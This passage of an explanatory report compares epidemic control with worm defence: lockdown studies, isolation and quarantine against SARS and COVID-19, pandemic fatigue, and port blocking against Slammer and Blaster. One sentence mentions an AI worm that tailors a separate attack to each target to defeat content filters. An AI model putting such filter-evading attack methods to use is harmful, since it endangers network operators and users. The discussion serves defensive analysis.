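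Critics objected to the selection of studies. Herby, Jonung and Hanke excluded epidemic models, arguing that such models often assume the effect they are supposed to measure. They also excluded studies of how soon governments acted, although the number of infections when a lockdown starts strongly affects how many people die. A government that waits until an epidemic is large before imposing strict rules ends up with both strict rules and many deaths, so comparing strictness with deaths makes its lockdown look useless. Barro tried to remove this bias for 1918.

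The weighting caused a further dispute. In a working paper of January 2022, the three economists had put the reduction at 0.2%. They gave the most weight to the studies with the smallest margins of error, and one study received most of the total weight. A small margin of error can result from a study's assumptions as well as from good data, so it is a weak reason for one study to outweigh all the others. The later estimate of 3.2% is less vulnerable to this objection, but it still depends on which studies they included.

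### Would an earlier British lockdown have saved lives?

On 16 March 2020, the British government advised people to avoid unnecessary contact, and on 23 March it ordered a lockdown. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, led by the former judge Heather Hallett, cited modelling in its November 2025 report, *Core decision-making and political governance*, and found that a lockdown on 16 March would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. It also found that a lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary if the government had introduced lesser restrictions sooner.

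The 48% reduction is smaller than steady exponential growth would imply. If infections had doubled every three days, a lockdown a week earlier would have started with 80% fewer infections. A 48% reduction corresponds to slightly less than one doubling in that week, which is consistent with people having already cut their contacts after the advice of 16 March.

In *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, Wood (2021) worked backwards from the dates of deaths without assuming that R changed on any particular day. He concluded that infections had probably begun to decline before the lockdown took effect. If he is right, advice and voluntary caution had already brought R below 1, and the lockdown made infections fall faster. But the time from infection to death varies from a few days to many weeks, so deaths show only roughly when infections peaked, and a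 difference of a few days is hard to establish.

### What both sides accept

Neither side disputes that the virus spreads through contact or that large reductions in contact slowed it in the spring of 2020. Both also agree that people began keeping their distance before governments ordered them to. Herby, Jonung and Hanke base their explanation on this early distancing, and Flaxman and colleagues acknowledged that their model left out gradual changes in behaviour.

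The dispute is about how much legal orders added to the distancing that people did because of information, advice and fear. *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2020) compared customer visits to American businesses on either side of boundaries where the rules differed. Visits fell by 60% overall, but legal restrictions accounted for only about seven percentage points of this. Infections do not fall in proportion to visits, and an order may matter most for the people least inclined to stay at home. Even so, distancing as a whole must have prevented far more deaths than stay-at-home orders alone.

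## When is it enough to isolate only the infected?

Lockdowns keep millions of healthy people at home because nobody knows who is infected. If health workers can recognise infected people early enough, isolating them and tracing their contacts can end an epidemic while most other people carry on as normal. This worked against SARS in 2003 but failed in most countries against COVID-19, even though the two viruses are closely related.

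### The condition for success

Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, worked out when isolation can succeed. It can prevent only the infections that a person would cause after somebody has recognised the disease. Let θ be the share of transmission that happens before symptoms appear or comes from people who never develop any. If everyone with symptoms goes into perfect isolation at once, then

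R with isolation = R × θ

The outbreak shrinks if this is below 1, which means that θ must be less than 1/R.

Suppose R is 3 and isolation stops all transmission after detection. If 10% of transmission happens before detection, each case infects 0.3 others on average, so 100 cases lead to 30 and then to nine. If 50% happens before detection, each case infects 1.5 others on average and the epidemic keeps growing.

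Real isolation is imperfect. If it prevents only a share e of the later transmission, R falls to R(1 − e + eθ). With an R of 3 and a θ of 10%, isolation that is 90% effective lowers R to 0.57, but isolation that is 75% effective lowers it only to 0.98. People who are ill but not yet isolated also keep infecting others, so in practice θ is the share of transmission that happens before isolation, and faster diagnosis can lower it.

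The table applies the formula for perfect isolation to Fraser and colleagues' estimates. They had no firm value of R for pandemic influenza, so the table uses 2 as an example.

| Infection | R | Transmission before symptoms | R with perfect isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2–4 | under 11% | under 0.5 |
| Smallpox | 4–10 | up to 20% | up to 2 |
| Influenza | 2 | 30–50% | 0.6–1 |
| HIV | up to 5 | over 80% | up to 5 |

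Contact tracing can prevent some of the transmission that isolation misses, because it finds infected people before they fall ill. In the simulations, it reduced transmission by up to another factor of four when isolation was more than 90% effective, which was enough to control smallpox. This is a best case, because the simulations assumed that tracers find every contact.

Influenza spreads too fast to be contained by isolating only the infected, although it looks almost controllable in the table. Symptoms appear about two days after infection, and people are infectious for only three or four days. If someone falls ill at work and stays until the evening, much of the time in which isolation could help has already passed.

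### Why isolation worked against SARS

SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome) appeared in China in November 2002. Health workers had stopped its spread by July 2003 without a vaccine. WHO's *Summary of probable SARS cases with onset of illness* (2015) lists 8,096 probable cases and 774 deaths.

Fraser and colleagues knew of no confirmed case in which someone without symptoms had passed on SARS. *Viral shedding patterns of coronavirus in patients* (2004) reports that nose and throat samples tested positive most often 6 to 11 days after the illness began. Health workers could therefore isolate a patient several days after symptoms began and still prevent much of the transmission. Throughout the epidemic in Hong Kong, patients waited two days or more before entering hospital.

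But the late peak also meant that patients were most infectious around the time they needed medical care. Health workers made up 21% of cases worldwide. In Toronto, 271 of 375 probable and suspected cases (72%) were linked to health care (McDonald, Simor and colleagues, 2004, *SARS in Healthcare Facilities, Toronto and Taiwan*).

Many of these infections came from patients whose SARS nobody had recognised. A man who entered a Toronto hospital on 7 March infected two other patients and a health worker before he died six days later. The hospital outbreak that followed had 128 cases. In Taipei, a hospital laundry worker kept working with diarrhoea and pneumonia, and exposure to him and the hospital led to at least 137 probable cases. Both men had symptoms, but isolation cannot prevent infections that happen before anyone recognises the disease. In *Late Recognition of SARS in Nosocomial Outbreak,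 Toronto*, Wong, Wallington and colleagues (2005) found that staff tended to recognise SARS late in patients who developed it in hospital, including those recovering from surgery.

By mid-May, Toronto seemed to be free of SARS, and officials relaxed the rules on protective equipment, but the virus was still spreading unnoticed between patients. *Hospital Preparedness and SARS* (Loutfy, Wallington and colleagues, 2004) reports that the second phase of the outbreak had 90 confirmed cases, and that more than 9,000 people had been in contact with confirmed or potential patients.

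Hospitals also took blanket measures. Those in Toronto and Taiwan screened everyone at the door, turned away most visitors and restricted transfers between hospitals. *SARS Transmission and Hospital Containment* (Gopalakrishna, Choo and colleagues, 2004) describes how Singapore contained one outbreak by closing an entire hospital and another by moving everyone who might be infected to a dedicated SARS hospital. Isolating known patients was not enough where staff could not tell who was infected, but the wider restrictions could often be limited to hospitals.

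### How many people in quarantine were infected?

Health authorities also quarantined people who might have been exposed to SARS. Beijing had 2,521 probable cases and quarantined about 30,000 people. CDC's *Efficiency of Quarantine During an Epidemic of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome* reports that 2.3% of those surveyed developed the disease. If that share held for all 30,000, about 690 of them fell ill, more than a quarter of the city's cases. CDC estimated that a narrower definition of exposure would have reduced the number quarantined by about 66%.

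Taiwan quarantined almost 1,000 people, mostly for ten days or more, for each suspected or probable case of SARS it found among them. CDC's *Use of Quarantine to Prevent Transmission of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome* reports that 112 of 50,319 close contacts of patients (0.22%) were diagnosed, as were 21 of 80,813 travellers from affected areas (0.03%). The true number of cases was probably lower, because only 21 of the 108 patients tested were positive, but the test also missed many infections. Even at the peak of the illness, only about 60% of nose and throat samples from probable SARS patients were positive.

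Quarantine may be worthwhile even when its yield is low, since one unrecognised patient started the Toronto hospital outbreak. But it prevents only the infections a person would have caused before being isolated. With an R of 3, a θ of 10% and prompt isolation, that is 0.3 infections per patient, or about 40 for Taiwan's 133 patients. If those patients would never have been isolated, it is about 400. Mass quarantine is therefore most useful when health workers are slow to find and isolate the sick. Contacts in Taiwan also had to take their temperature two or three times a day, and for SARS that alone might have achieved much of the benefit without confining them.

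*Optimizing severe acute respiratory syndrome response strategies* (2007) estimates that Taiwan could have quarantined about 64% fewer people, with little loss of effectiveness, by limiting quarantine to those with known exposure to a patient. Taiwan also screened for fever and required masks in many places, so it is unclear how much quarantine contributed to ending the epidemic.

### Why isolation was not enough against COVID-19

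People infected with COVID-19 often pass it on before they feel ill. *SARS-CoV-2 Transmission From People Without COVID-19 Symptoms* (Johansson, Quandelacy and colleagues, 2021) estimated that 59% of transmission came from people without symptoms, made up of 35% from people who later fell ill and 24% from people who never did. If R were 2.5, perfectly isolating everyone with symptoms would lower it only to about 1.5.

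Their model assumed that people who never develop symptoms are 75% as infectious as those who do, which may be too high. *Occurrence and transmission potential of asymptomatic and presymptomatic SARS-CoV-2 infections*, a systematic review, found that contacts of people who never develop symptoms were about a third as likely to catch the virus as contacts of people who do. With that figure, the model's 59% falls to about 53%, and R with isolation is still about 1.3. Isolation alone would be enough only if people were most infectious well after their symptoms began. In the model's most favourable case, where infectiousness peaks two days after symptoms begin and people who never develop symptoms don't transmit the virus, θ is a little over 25%. But in the studies that Johansson and colleagues cite, the peak comes no later than 1.2 days after symptoms begin.

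Isolation can still make a lockdown less strict. Without isolation, an R of 2.5 requires everyone to cut their contacts by 60%. If perfect isolation has already lowered R to 1.5, a cut of about a third is enough.

Testing can lower θ further because it finds infected people who have no symptoms. Thompson, Bansal and colleagues (2026), in *Infectious disease outbreak controllability*, credit mass testing and contact tracing with reducing transmission in South Korea early in the pandemic, while Italy and the UK needed stricter measures. But testing and tracing depend on laboratories and staff, and an epidemic can exceed their capacity. Masks and limits on gatherings work about as well in a large outbreak as in a small one, although they burden far more people.

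### Restricting the vulnerable instead of the infected

A government that cannot find most infected people can still target restrictions at those most likely to die. *Optimal Targeted Lockdowns in a Multigroup SIR Model* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2021) compares this approach with a uniform lockdown of American adults. Its model has three age groups, 20–49, 50–64 and 65 or over, which mix equally. It assumes an R of 1.9, that a full lockdown removes 75% of a person's contacts, and that only 10% of infected people go into isolation. Restrictions can end when a vaccine and a cure arrive.

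Keeping deaths below 0.1% of adults with the same rules for every age required a full or partial lockdown for almost a year and a half, which cost up to 25.9% of one year's GDP. Lockdowns that differed by age kept deaths equally low for about 17.6%. Almost all of the saving came from stricter rules for people over 65, but younger people still needed substantial restrictions because they could infect older people.

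Two assumptions favour the targeted policy. People over 65 earn about a quarter as much as younger adults in the model, so keeping them at home reduces output only slightly, however hard it is on them. The targeted policy can also lock down everyone over 65, while the uniform policy can lock down at most 70% of any group because some people have to do essential work. Part of the saving may come from this stricter lockdown of older people. An earlier version of the paper, *Optimal Targeted Lockdowns in a Multi-Group SIR Model* (2020), concludes that targeting works best when governments also reduce contact between age groups and isolate more of the infected.

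### Blocking infected machines or filtering a worm's traffic

When a worm breaks out, network operators face a similar choice between blocking each infected machine and finding and stopping the worm's traffic everywhere. Moore and colleagues simulated both defences against Code Red, a 2001 worm, first assuming that every uninfected machine took part.

In address blocking, machines refuse all traffic from a shared list of infected computers. Each infected computer keeps spreading the worm until its own address is on the list, so Fraser and colleagues' condition applies. The defence therefore had to react within twenty minutes, the time a copy needed to find another computer to infect. If the defence took two hours or more, the worm reached every vulnerable machine within a day.

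In content filtering, machines refuse any traffic that contains a recognisable piece of the worm's code, whoever sends it, so a single detection protects against every copy. Filtering limited Code Red to 1% of vulnerable machines if it began within two hours, while address blocking had to begin within 20 minutes. To limit a worm ten times as fast as Code Red to 10% of machines, address blocking had to begin within three minutes and filtering within 18. At a hundred times Code Red's speed, even filtering had to begin within about two minutes. Slammer's early victims each infected about seven others a minute, so address blocking would have had to begin within about nine seconds.

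Content filtering screens everyone's traffic but blocks only the worm, so legitimate traffic continues. Public health has no equivalent, because a lockdown cannot cancel only the meetings where someone would catch the virus. Port blocking is closer to a lockdown, since it blocks all traffic to a service, legitimate or not.

Moore and colleagues then repeated the simulation with a map of the real internet in July 2001, in which only some networks filtered Code Red after two hours:

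| Who filtered traffic | Vulnerable machines infected after a day |
|---|---|
| Customers in 75% of networks, at their own borders | over 25% |
| The 20 best-connected providers | a minority |
| The 40 best-connected providers | under 5% |

A few large providers achieved more than thousands of smaller networks because they also carry other networks' traffic. The ten best-connected providers were on about 90% of the paths between vulnerable machines. But even with the top hundred taking part, faster worms still spread through the few paths left open. The internet's structure has changed since 2001, so these numbers don't reliably indicate how many providers would have to cooperate today. They do show that a defence against a fast worm needs almost complete coverage as well as speed.

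### Automatic isolation and false alarms

People can rarely react within minutes, so software has to isolate machines automatically. Moore and colleagues describe a proposed system that detects infected machines inside a company and sets the firewall to block the ports through which they spread the worm. They judged that this system could not contain an epidemic by itself, but that its components could be useful in a larger one.

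Automatic isolation can also disconnect healthy machines. Suppose ten of a company's 10,000 computers are infected, and a detector recognises all ten but wrongly flags 1% of the others. Isolating every flagged machine would disconnect about 100 healthy computers along with the ten infected ones. Taiwan's quarantine isolated far more healthy people for each infected person, but most people can stay at home for ten days with some support, while a hospital may not be able to go an hour without its patient records.

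False alarms do less harm when the response is milder. Schneier describes products that check computers before they join a private network and move those that fail to a restricted section, where they can do little except download updates. These products check for missing patches as well as infections, so they also restrict machines that are vulnerable but not infected.

Throttling limits how quickly a machine can connect to machines it has not contacted before. Ordinary programs rarely need many new connections at once, but a worm that probes random addresses does. Throttling every machine could slow a worm by up to ten times with little effect on most legitimate traffic. The worm would still grow exponentially, but defenders using address blocking would have more than three hours to react to Code Red instead of twenty minutes.

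### Infections that hide

A worm can avoid detection by hiding its traffic in a machine's normal communications. It may then have to spread slowly, but slow spread helps defenders only if they notice the worm. If each infected machine infects one new machine a day and goes unnoticed for ten days, the worm has an R of 10 before isolation begins. Code Red would have had an R of about 9 against a defence that took three hours to react. Isolation has the same weakness against HIV, because people can pass it on for years before they fall ill.

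A content filter that recognises one copy of a worm may miss the next if the worm changes its code as it spreads. If every copy needs its own filter, content filtering works no better than address blocking. The AI worm built by Guan and colleagues generates a separate attack for each target, which would probably make filters less effective in a similar way. Throttling avoids this problem because it does not depend on recognising the worm, but it works less well against a worm that needs few new connections.

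### Choosing between targeted and blanket measures

Isolating only the infected is enough if R × θ is below 1, where θ is the share of transmission that happens before responders find and separate the infected host. If R × θ is above 1, everyone must also reduce their contacts by a fraction of at least 1 − 1/(R × θ). For example, if R is 3 and half of transmission happens before isolation, R × θ is 1.5, so everyone must give up at least a third of their contacts. Without isolation, they would have to give up at least two thirds.

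This calculation assumes that responders can keep up with the number of cases. Thompson and colleagues warn that isolation and tracing may be unable to contain an outbreak once cases exceed testing or tracing capacity. Blanket measures then have to shrink the outbreak before isolation can contain it.

At the start of an outbreak, nobody knows θ. Fraser and colleagues suggest estimating it from the first few hundred infections, but an epidemic that doubles every three days grows 128-fold in three weeks. When an outbreak is growing that fast, starting with blanket measures is usually safer. These should cover the smallest area likely to contain all the infected hosts, such as a hospital or one part of a network. Responders can relax the measures once they are finding most infected hosts before those hosts infect others. A lack of new known cases is not enough, because Toronto had none when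 it relaxed its precautions and the virus was still spreading between patients.

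## How long do people keep to restrictions?

Blanket measures have to stay in force until responders can find most infected people or a vaccine arrives, and either can take months. Surveys suggest that most people kept to most of the rules for that long during the COVID-19 pandemic. But people also went out more as 2020 went on, and the easing of the rules explains only part of the increase. Politicians and journalists began to speak of pandemic fatigue.

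"Pandemic fatigue" can mean that people feel tired of the rules, that they follow them less, or that the rules have less effect on transmission. One can happen without the others. People who are sick of staying at home may stay there anyway, and a rule that everyone obeys has little effect if people had already given up the contacts it forbids. *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale* uses the term only for the feeling, a growing weariness with recommended precautions and a loss of motivation to follow them.

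### What people did during 2020

Imperial College London and the polling company YouGov regularly asked people in 14 countries which precautions they were taking. The table shows how the answers, on a five-point scale, changed from the first month after each country introduced compulsory measures. The figures are based on almost 239,000 responses between April and November 2020 and are adjusted for how strict the rules were at the time.

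| Precaution | After 5–6 months | After 7–8 months |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding gatherings | −0.68 | −0.54 |
| Avoiding going out | −0.54 | −0.46 |
| Wearing a mask | +0.73 | +0.99 |

Phone location data from 124 countries show a larger decline in distancing. Within six months, visits to shops and places of recreation had regained almost half of their initial fall, again allowing for changes in the rules. Adjusting for deaths, temperature and online searches about COVID-19 lowers this to about a third. Distancing then increased slightly in the autumn.

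People seem to have kept to the precautions that demanded little of them and dropped the rest. Wearing a mask is little trouble and becomes a habit, while each further week without seeing friends is harder than the last. ContagionLive's *Drop in Adherence to Nonpharmaceutical Interventions Reflects Pandemic Fatigue* reports that in an American survey, the share of people who avoided restaurants fell from 87% to 66% between April and November 2020, while the share who wore masks rose from 39% to 89%. Habit was not the only reason for the rise, since masks also became easier to buy and official advice on them became clearer. Still, the rise is hard to explain if people were tiring of all precautions.

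Distancing declined less in countries where people tend to trust strangers. After six to seven months, visits to shops and places of recreation had rebounded by about 15 percentage points less there than in other countries, adjusting for income and inequality. Trust in strangers may have helped because staying at home does little to stop an epidemic unless others do it too. Trust in institutions made little difference.

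### Did lockdowns lose their effect?

*Lockdown Fatigue* (Goldstein, Levy Yeyati and Sartorio, 2021) examined 152 countries up to the end of 2020. It used an Oxford University index that rates the strictness of closures, gathering bans and travel rules from 0 to 100, and estimated how R and deaths changed in the 90 days after a government tightened its rules. Raising the index by one standard deviation lowered R by up to 10% and deaths by up to 75% below their expected course. The effect on deaths can be much larger because a reduction in R compounds with each generation of infection. After twelve generations, or about two months, a 10% lower R means 72% fewer new infections.

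Once a country had spent 120 days under strict lockdown, not necessarily in a row, further tightening reduced deaths significantly less. But its effects on R and on how many people went to work were not significantly different. If people had largely stopped complying, both effects should have weakened. The estimates of R depend on reported cases and are imprecise, so a real weakening of the effect on R could have gone undetected.

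Goldstein and colleagues found that reductions in travel to work also had less effect on deaths after 120 days. They suggest that people had become careless about masks and distancing, but the surveys show that mask wearing increased. They also mention better testing and treatment as possible reasons. The early effect could have been overestimated too, because the first lockdowns came when frightened people were already cutting their contacts. The study is therefore weaker evidence that fatigue was the cause than that later lockdowns prevented a smaller share of deaths.

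### The case against the idea of fatigue

In *The concept of “fatigue” in tackling covid-19* (The BMJ, 2020), the psychologists Susan Michie, Robert West and Nigel Harvey object to the term “fatigue” and point out that British surveys showed no continuing decline in adherence. The share of people following most of the rules stayed high from March, while the share following all of them fell at first but hardly changed after July. Part of that fall came after the government defended an adviser who many people believed had broken the rules, which suggests a loss of trust more than tiredness.

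Reicher and Drury report in *Pandemic fatigue?* that around 90% or more of people in Britain still kept their distance, wore masks and followed hygiene rules most of the time during the second lockdown, but only about 18% of infected people and their contacts self-isolated. Michie and her co-authors note that this figure had been low throughout the pandemic, so growing fatigue cannot explain it. In the first lockdown, the poorest people were three times less likely to self-isolate than the richest, although they were equally willing.

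In New York, where the city offered people money, hotel rooms, food and pet care, as many as 95% isolated. The evidence includes a personal communication from one of the mayor's advisers, so it is weaker than the British survey data. But even a much smaller improvement would be valuable. Suppose R is 2.5 and half of transmission happens before people could isolate. If 18% of infected people isolate once they can, R falls only to about 2.3, and everyone has to cut their contacts by 56% to stop the epidemic. If 95% isolate, R falls to 1.3 and a 24% cut is enough.

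The British surveys are compatible with the phone data, because someone who follows most of the rules can still meet more people every month, and people may overstate their own compliance in surveys. Distancing declined at least as steeply in rich countries as in poor ones, so lack of money explains the decline less well than it explains who was unable to isolate. Financial hardship may still have become more important over time. *Predictors for adherent behavior in the COVID-19 pandemic* cites a survey of 20,054 people in Spain, in which psychological burden was the best predictor of adherence in spring 2020, but economic burden mattered more by September.

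There is some direct evidence that fatigue affects behaviour. In surveys of more than 34,000 people in Denmark and Germany, those who reported more fatigue also reported taking fewer precautions. The researchers then manipulated motivation in an online experiment with 1,584 participants, and the less motivated participants were less willing to follow the recommendations. This shows an effect on intentions, but not how much of the decline in distancing during 2020 came from fatigue.

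### Fatigue as a reason to wait

Until the weekend of 14 and 15 March 2020, Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, and Patrick Vallance, the UK government's chief scientific adviser, advised delaying restrictions until infections were closer to their peak. They thought the public might tire of restrictions that began too early and lasted too long, according to The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report*. By 16 March, 681 behavioural scientists had signed an open letter asking the government for its evidence that such fatigue exists. Harvey (2020) writes in *Behavioral Fatigue* that the government produced none.

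*Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025) found that sometimes nobody was accountable for behavioural advice because several teams inside and outside government were giving it. The report uses the advice on fatigue as an example. The belief in fatigue was only one reason for the late lockdown. The government's scientists also underestimated how fast the virus was spreading and wanted to let immunity build up, according to the BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*. Nobody can say how many of the roughly 23,000 deaths that the inquiry linked to the late lockdown were due to the belief in fatigue.

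Even if people tire of restrictions, waiting to impose them usually makes the problem worse. When infections double every three days, a week's delay multiplies them by five. If they then halve every ten days under lockdown, undoing that week's growth takes an extra 23 days of lockdown. Delaying restrictions so that people don't tire of them before the peak makes sense only if the government intends to let most of the epidemic happen and only flatten its peak.

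Reicher and Drury report that the fatigue argument returned that autumn as a reason for delaying the short "circuit breaker" lockdown that government advisers had called for on 21 September. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* concludes that a circuit breaker in late September or early October could have shortened, or possibly prevented, England's November lockdown.

### Two restrictions that ended under pressure

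San Francisco made masks compulsory in late October 1918. Most residents complied, and the city lifted the order on 21 November. When influenza returned, the city ordered masks again from 17 January 1919. This time, opponents founded an Anti-Mask League and held a large public meeting, and the city dropped the order on 1 February. Infections were already falling, so the protests may only have hastened its end. But even a minor inconvenience can evidently provoke resistance, especially when people thought they had finished with it.

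*Behavioural responses to influenza pandemics* (Balinska and Rizzo, 2009) reports that people complied less as their initial fear declined, and that some governments did not bring distancing back for the second wave because it had been so disruptive.

For almost three years, China's government tried to eliminate every outbreak of COVID-19, a policy known as zero-COVID. The Omicron variant made this much harder, and in the spring of 2022 Shanghai's 25 million people spent about two months in lockdown. On 24 November, a fire in an apartment block in Ürümqi killed ten people. Many Chinese believed the restrictions had kept the victims from escaping, which officials denied, and protests spread to Shanghai, Beijing and other cities. On 7 December, the government allowed most infected people to isolate at home and ended most lockdowns and compulsory tests.

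The protests were one of several causes. The government had already loosened some rules on 11 November, local authorities were running short of money, and reported infections had reached a record despite the restrictions. Whatever the main reason, the policy ended at the start of winter, when only about 40% of people over 80 had received a booster vaccination. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy*, estimate that 1.87 million more people than expected died in the following two months. They had to extrapolate from university obituaries and internet searches, so their range is wide, from 0.7 to 4.4 million. New Zealand and Australia had chosen when to reopen, and did so after vaccinating most adults.

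### How security rules wear away

Machines enforce many of the rules in a computer network, so a block stays in place until someone changes it. Pressure to change it comes from people whose work it interrupts. In *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security rules. Employees weighed the effort against the benefit, and the researchers propose that each person will put only a limited amount of effort into security before starting to cut corners. This resembles the decline in burdensome distancing, but 17 interviews cannot show how common cutting corners is or whether it increases over time.

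*Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations* (Koppel, Smith and colleagues, 2015) describes hospital staff who shared passwords or put cups over the sensors that would have logged them out when they stepped away. They were mostly trying to treat patients without delay, so reminding them of the rules would probably have achieved little.

Firewall rules can also weaken as exceptions accumulate. An administrator opens a path for a supplier or a new program, and nobody closes it when it is no longer needed. *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors* (Wool, 2004) examined 37 corporate firewalls and found more errors in those with more complicated rules. This fits the idea that exceptions accumulate, but the study did not follow the same firewalls over time. There is even less evidence about emergency blocks. Internet providers have a reason to lift a block when paying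 customers complain, but there seems to be no systematic record of how often or how soon they do so.

A few exceptions can do more damage in a computer network than a few rule-breakers do in an epidemic. If people resume 10% of the contacts they gave up, transmission rises roughly in proportion, but a single forgotten exception may let a worm into a part of the network that was supposed to be separate.

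### Choosing measures that can last

A measure that has to last for months should put little burden on the people it affects. Some measures are easy to live with from the start, such as masks against a virus or throttling against a worm. Others become bearable if someone else pays, as New York did for people in isolation. A company can do something similar by giving staff an approved way to do their work before blocking the one they use. The Habsburg monarchy kept its cordon going partly by making the guards serve unpaid, which a modern government or company could hardly do.

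Disruptive measures are better used early and briefly. *Understanding public support for COVID-19 pandemic mitigation measures over time* cites a German experiment in which a longer lockdown reduced public acceptance more than a stricter one. The participants judged hypothetical lockdowns, so the result is only suggestive, but it supports choosing a few strict weeks over months of milder rules if both would prevent the same number of infections. The same reasoning supports giving every firewall exception an expiry date, so that someone has to justify keeping a path open rather than remember to close it.

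## What did emergency port blocking achieve against Slammer, Blaster and WannaCry?

A port is a numbered channel that a service on a computer uses, such as port 80 for web pages. Port blocking means refusing all traffic to a given port, whether from a worm or a legitimate user.

Network operators have tried emergency port blocking against three large worms. Their blocks came too late to protect machines from Slammer in January 2003, and it is unclear how many they protected from Blaster that August. WannaCry stopped in May 2017 because a researcher registered a domain name. The port blocks that helped most against it were probably ones that providers had put in place more than a decade earlier and never removed.

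### Slammer: blocks after the infection

Slammer attacked Microsoft's database software and began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday, 25 January 2003. The worm fitted into one small packet and needed no reply from its target, so an infected machine could send out copies as fast as its internet connection allowed. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) measured an early doubling time of 8.5 seconds, a rate at which one infected machine becomes 75,000 in less than two and a half minutes. Growth slowed after about three minutes because the copies were congesting the connections they shared. Even so, the paper found that the worm had infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

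*Inside the Slammer Worm* concludes that blocking the worm's port did nothing to limit Slammer's spread. Many network administrators were blocking the port within an hour, which was fast for people responding in the middle of the American night, but by then the worm had already infected almost every vulnerable machine.

The blocks were useful anyway, because Slammer carried no destructive code and did its damage through the traffic it created. Its packets filled connections and crashed routers. Airlines cancelled flights, some of Bank of America's cash machines stopped working, and emergency call handlers in Bellevue, Washington, could not use their data-entry terminals. Blocking the port relieved the congestion while the machines were still infected.

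Blocking Slammer's port disrupted little legitimate traffic because hardly anyone needed to reach a company's database through it from outside, so almost everything the filters stopped came from the worm. If Slammer had used the port for web pages or domain name lookups, blocking it could have done more harm than the worm.

The congestion also alerted administrators to Slammer. If the worm had stopped sending copies after ten minutes, they would probably have needed hours or days to identify the attack, and might never have found many of the infected machines.

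### Blaster: a worm with advance warning

Blaster attacked a service built into Windows and reached home computers as well as companies. Defenders had more warning this time. Microsoft released a patch on 16 July 2003, and ten days later somebody published working attack code. At the end of July, the US Department of Homeland Security suggested that internet providers consider blocking three Windows ports. The worm appeared on 11 August. Infections doubled about every nine minutes, more than sixty times slower than Slammer's.

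Some providers acted before Blaster arrived. Cox, an American cable company, was already blocking port 445, one of the three ports. It expected to block port 135, which Blaster would use, in all its markets by 10 August, according to a company notice copied in *Cox is blocking port 135* (Joey, 2003). PacBell, a Californian provider, seems to have begun only on the morning of 12 August, after the outbreak had peaked. The number of machines seen searching for new victims had started to fall within eight hours of the worm's appearance, and then halved about every twelve hours for four days.

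By 13 August, at least parts of the Cox, Charter, Comcast and SBC networks were blocking the Windows ports. *ISP's save the Inet from Blaster?* (Durron, 2003) suggested that these blocks had kept Blaster from becoming far worse than Slammer. The early blocks may have helped, but Blaster was also slower by design. It had to open a connection to each target and wait for a reply, whereas Slammer sent its packet without waiting.

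Providers reported mixed results. An engineer at FCI Broadband, a Canadian provider, wrote that blocking had significantly reduced the company's infection rate (Segal, 2003, *Port blocking last resort in fight against virus*). The network engineer Sean Donelan had asked several providers and heard that those with blocks had essentially as many incidents as those without, and no lasting drop in help desk calls. In *Any actual data to back up blocking Netbios ports?* (Donelan, 2003), he asked supporters of blocking what their control groups were.

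Both accounts could be right, because Donelan was counting incidents of every kind, and most viruses at the time spread through email and the web. A provider that blocked ports could therefore have had fewer Blaster infections but almost as many incidents overall. Neither engineer published figures, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

Blocks also made Blaster harder to measure. Researchers tracked the worm by watching about 16 million unused internet addresses and counting the machines that tried to connect to them. If a provider blocks outgoing traffic on the worm's port, its infected customers disappear from this count even though they still have the worm. The monitor never recorded more than 106,000 infected addresses in a day, while Microsoft reported that its removal tool had helped clean 8 million computers in January 2004. The blocks may therefore have caused part of the apparent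 decline in August 2003 by hiding infections.

### What the Blaster blocks broke

Outlook, Microsoft's email program, also used the blocked port to connect to company mail servers, so some people working from home lost access to their work email. Cox advised them to use a virtual private network, an encrypted connection into the company's network. Udell (2003), in *TCP 135 and the loss of end-to-end*, describes a test of four home connections, each from a different provider. Two let Outlook through and two did not, so access to work email depended on the provider.

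Few customers seem to have complained. FCI Broadband heard from one, a seller of hosted mailboxes, and exempted that company's addresses. But the block cut off such a business's entire service. In *What do you want your ISP to block today?* (2003), a debate that September on the NANOG mailing list for North American network operators, the security researcher Johannes Ullrich argued that consumer providers should block four Windows ports as close to the customer as possible. Someone replied that many people used those ports legitimately every day.

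An Australian provider blocked ten ports for every customer by default but let anyone who needed them switch the block off. Dudney (2003), in *Internet Service Providers*, explains that the provider did not make the block opt-in because most customers who understood the offer would already have had protection, and those who needed it would never have signed up. The provider left the web port open despite attacks on it because too many customers depended on it. Dudney reports that security improved significantly without harm to customers' connections, although this is only one provider's experience.

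### Infections behind the block

A block at the provider does not protect computers on the same local network from each other. One engineer wrote to NANOG's list during the outbreak that a single infected machine would infect every vulnerable machine on its local network, whatever the provider blocked. He still defended blocking as a way to stop a network from sending its "trash" to others. An employee whose laptop caught Blaster at home could carry the worm past the company's firewall the next morning. Blaster was well suited to spreading within a local network because it began about 40% of its searches among addresses close to its own.

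A firewall on each computer covers this gap, since it keeps blocking wherever the laptop goes. In 2004, Microsoft released Service Pack 2, a large update to Windows XP that turned on an improved firewall by default. Microsoft later found few Blaster infections on computers with the update, according to eWeek's *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming*. The firewall was probably not the only reason, since people who installed the update may also have been more careful in general, and most of them had turned on automatic patches.

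Blaster survived on other machines and was still infecting new ones a year after the patch and the port blocks. In August and September 2004, researchers saw it coming from more than 200,000 addresses. Even after they grouped neighbouring addresses together, 73% of the groups had not appeared in the original outbreak.

### Emergency blocks that became permanent

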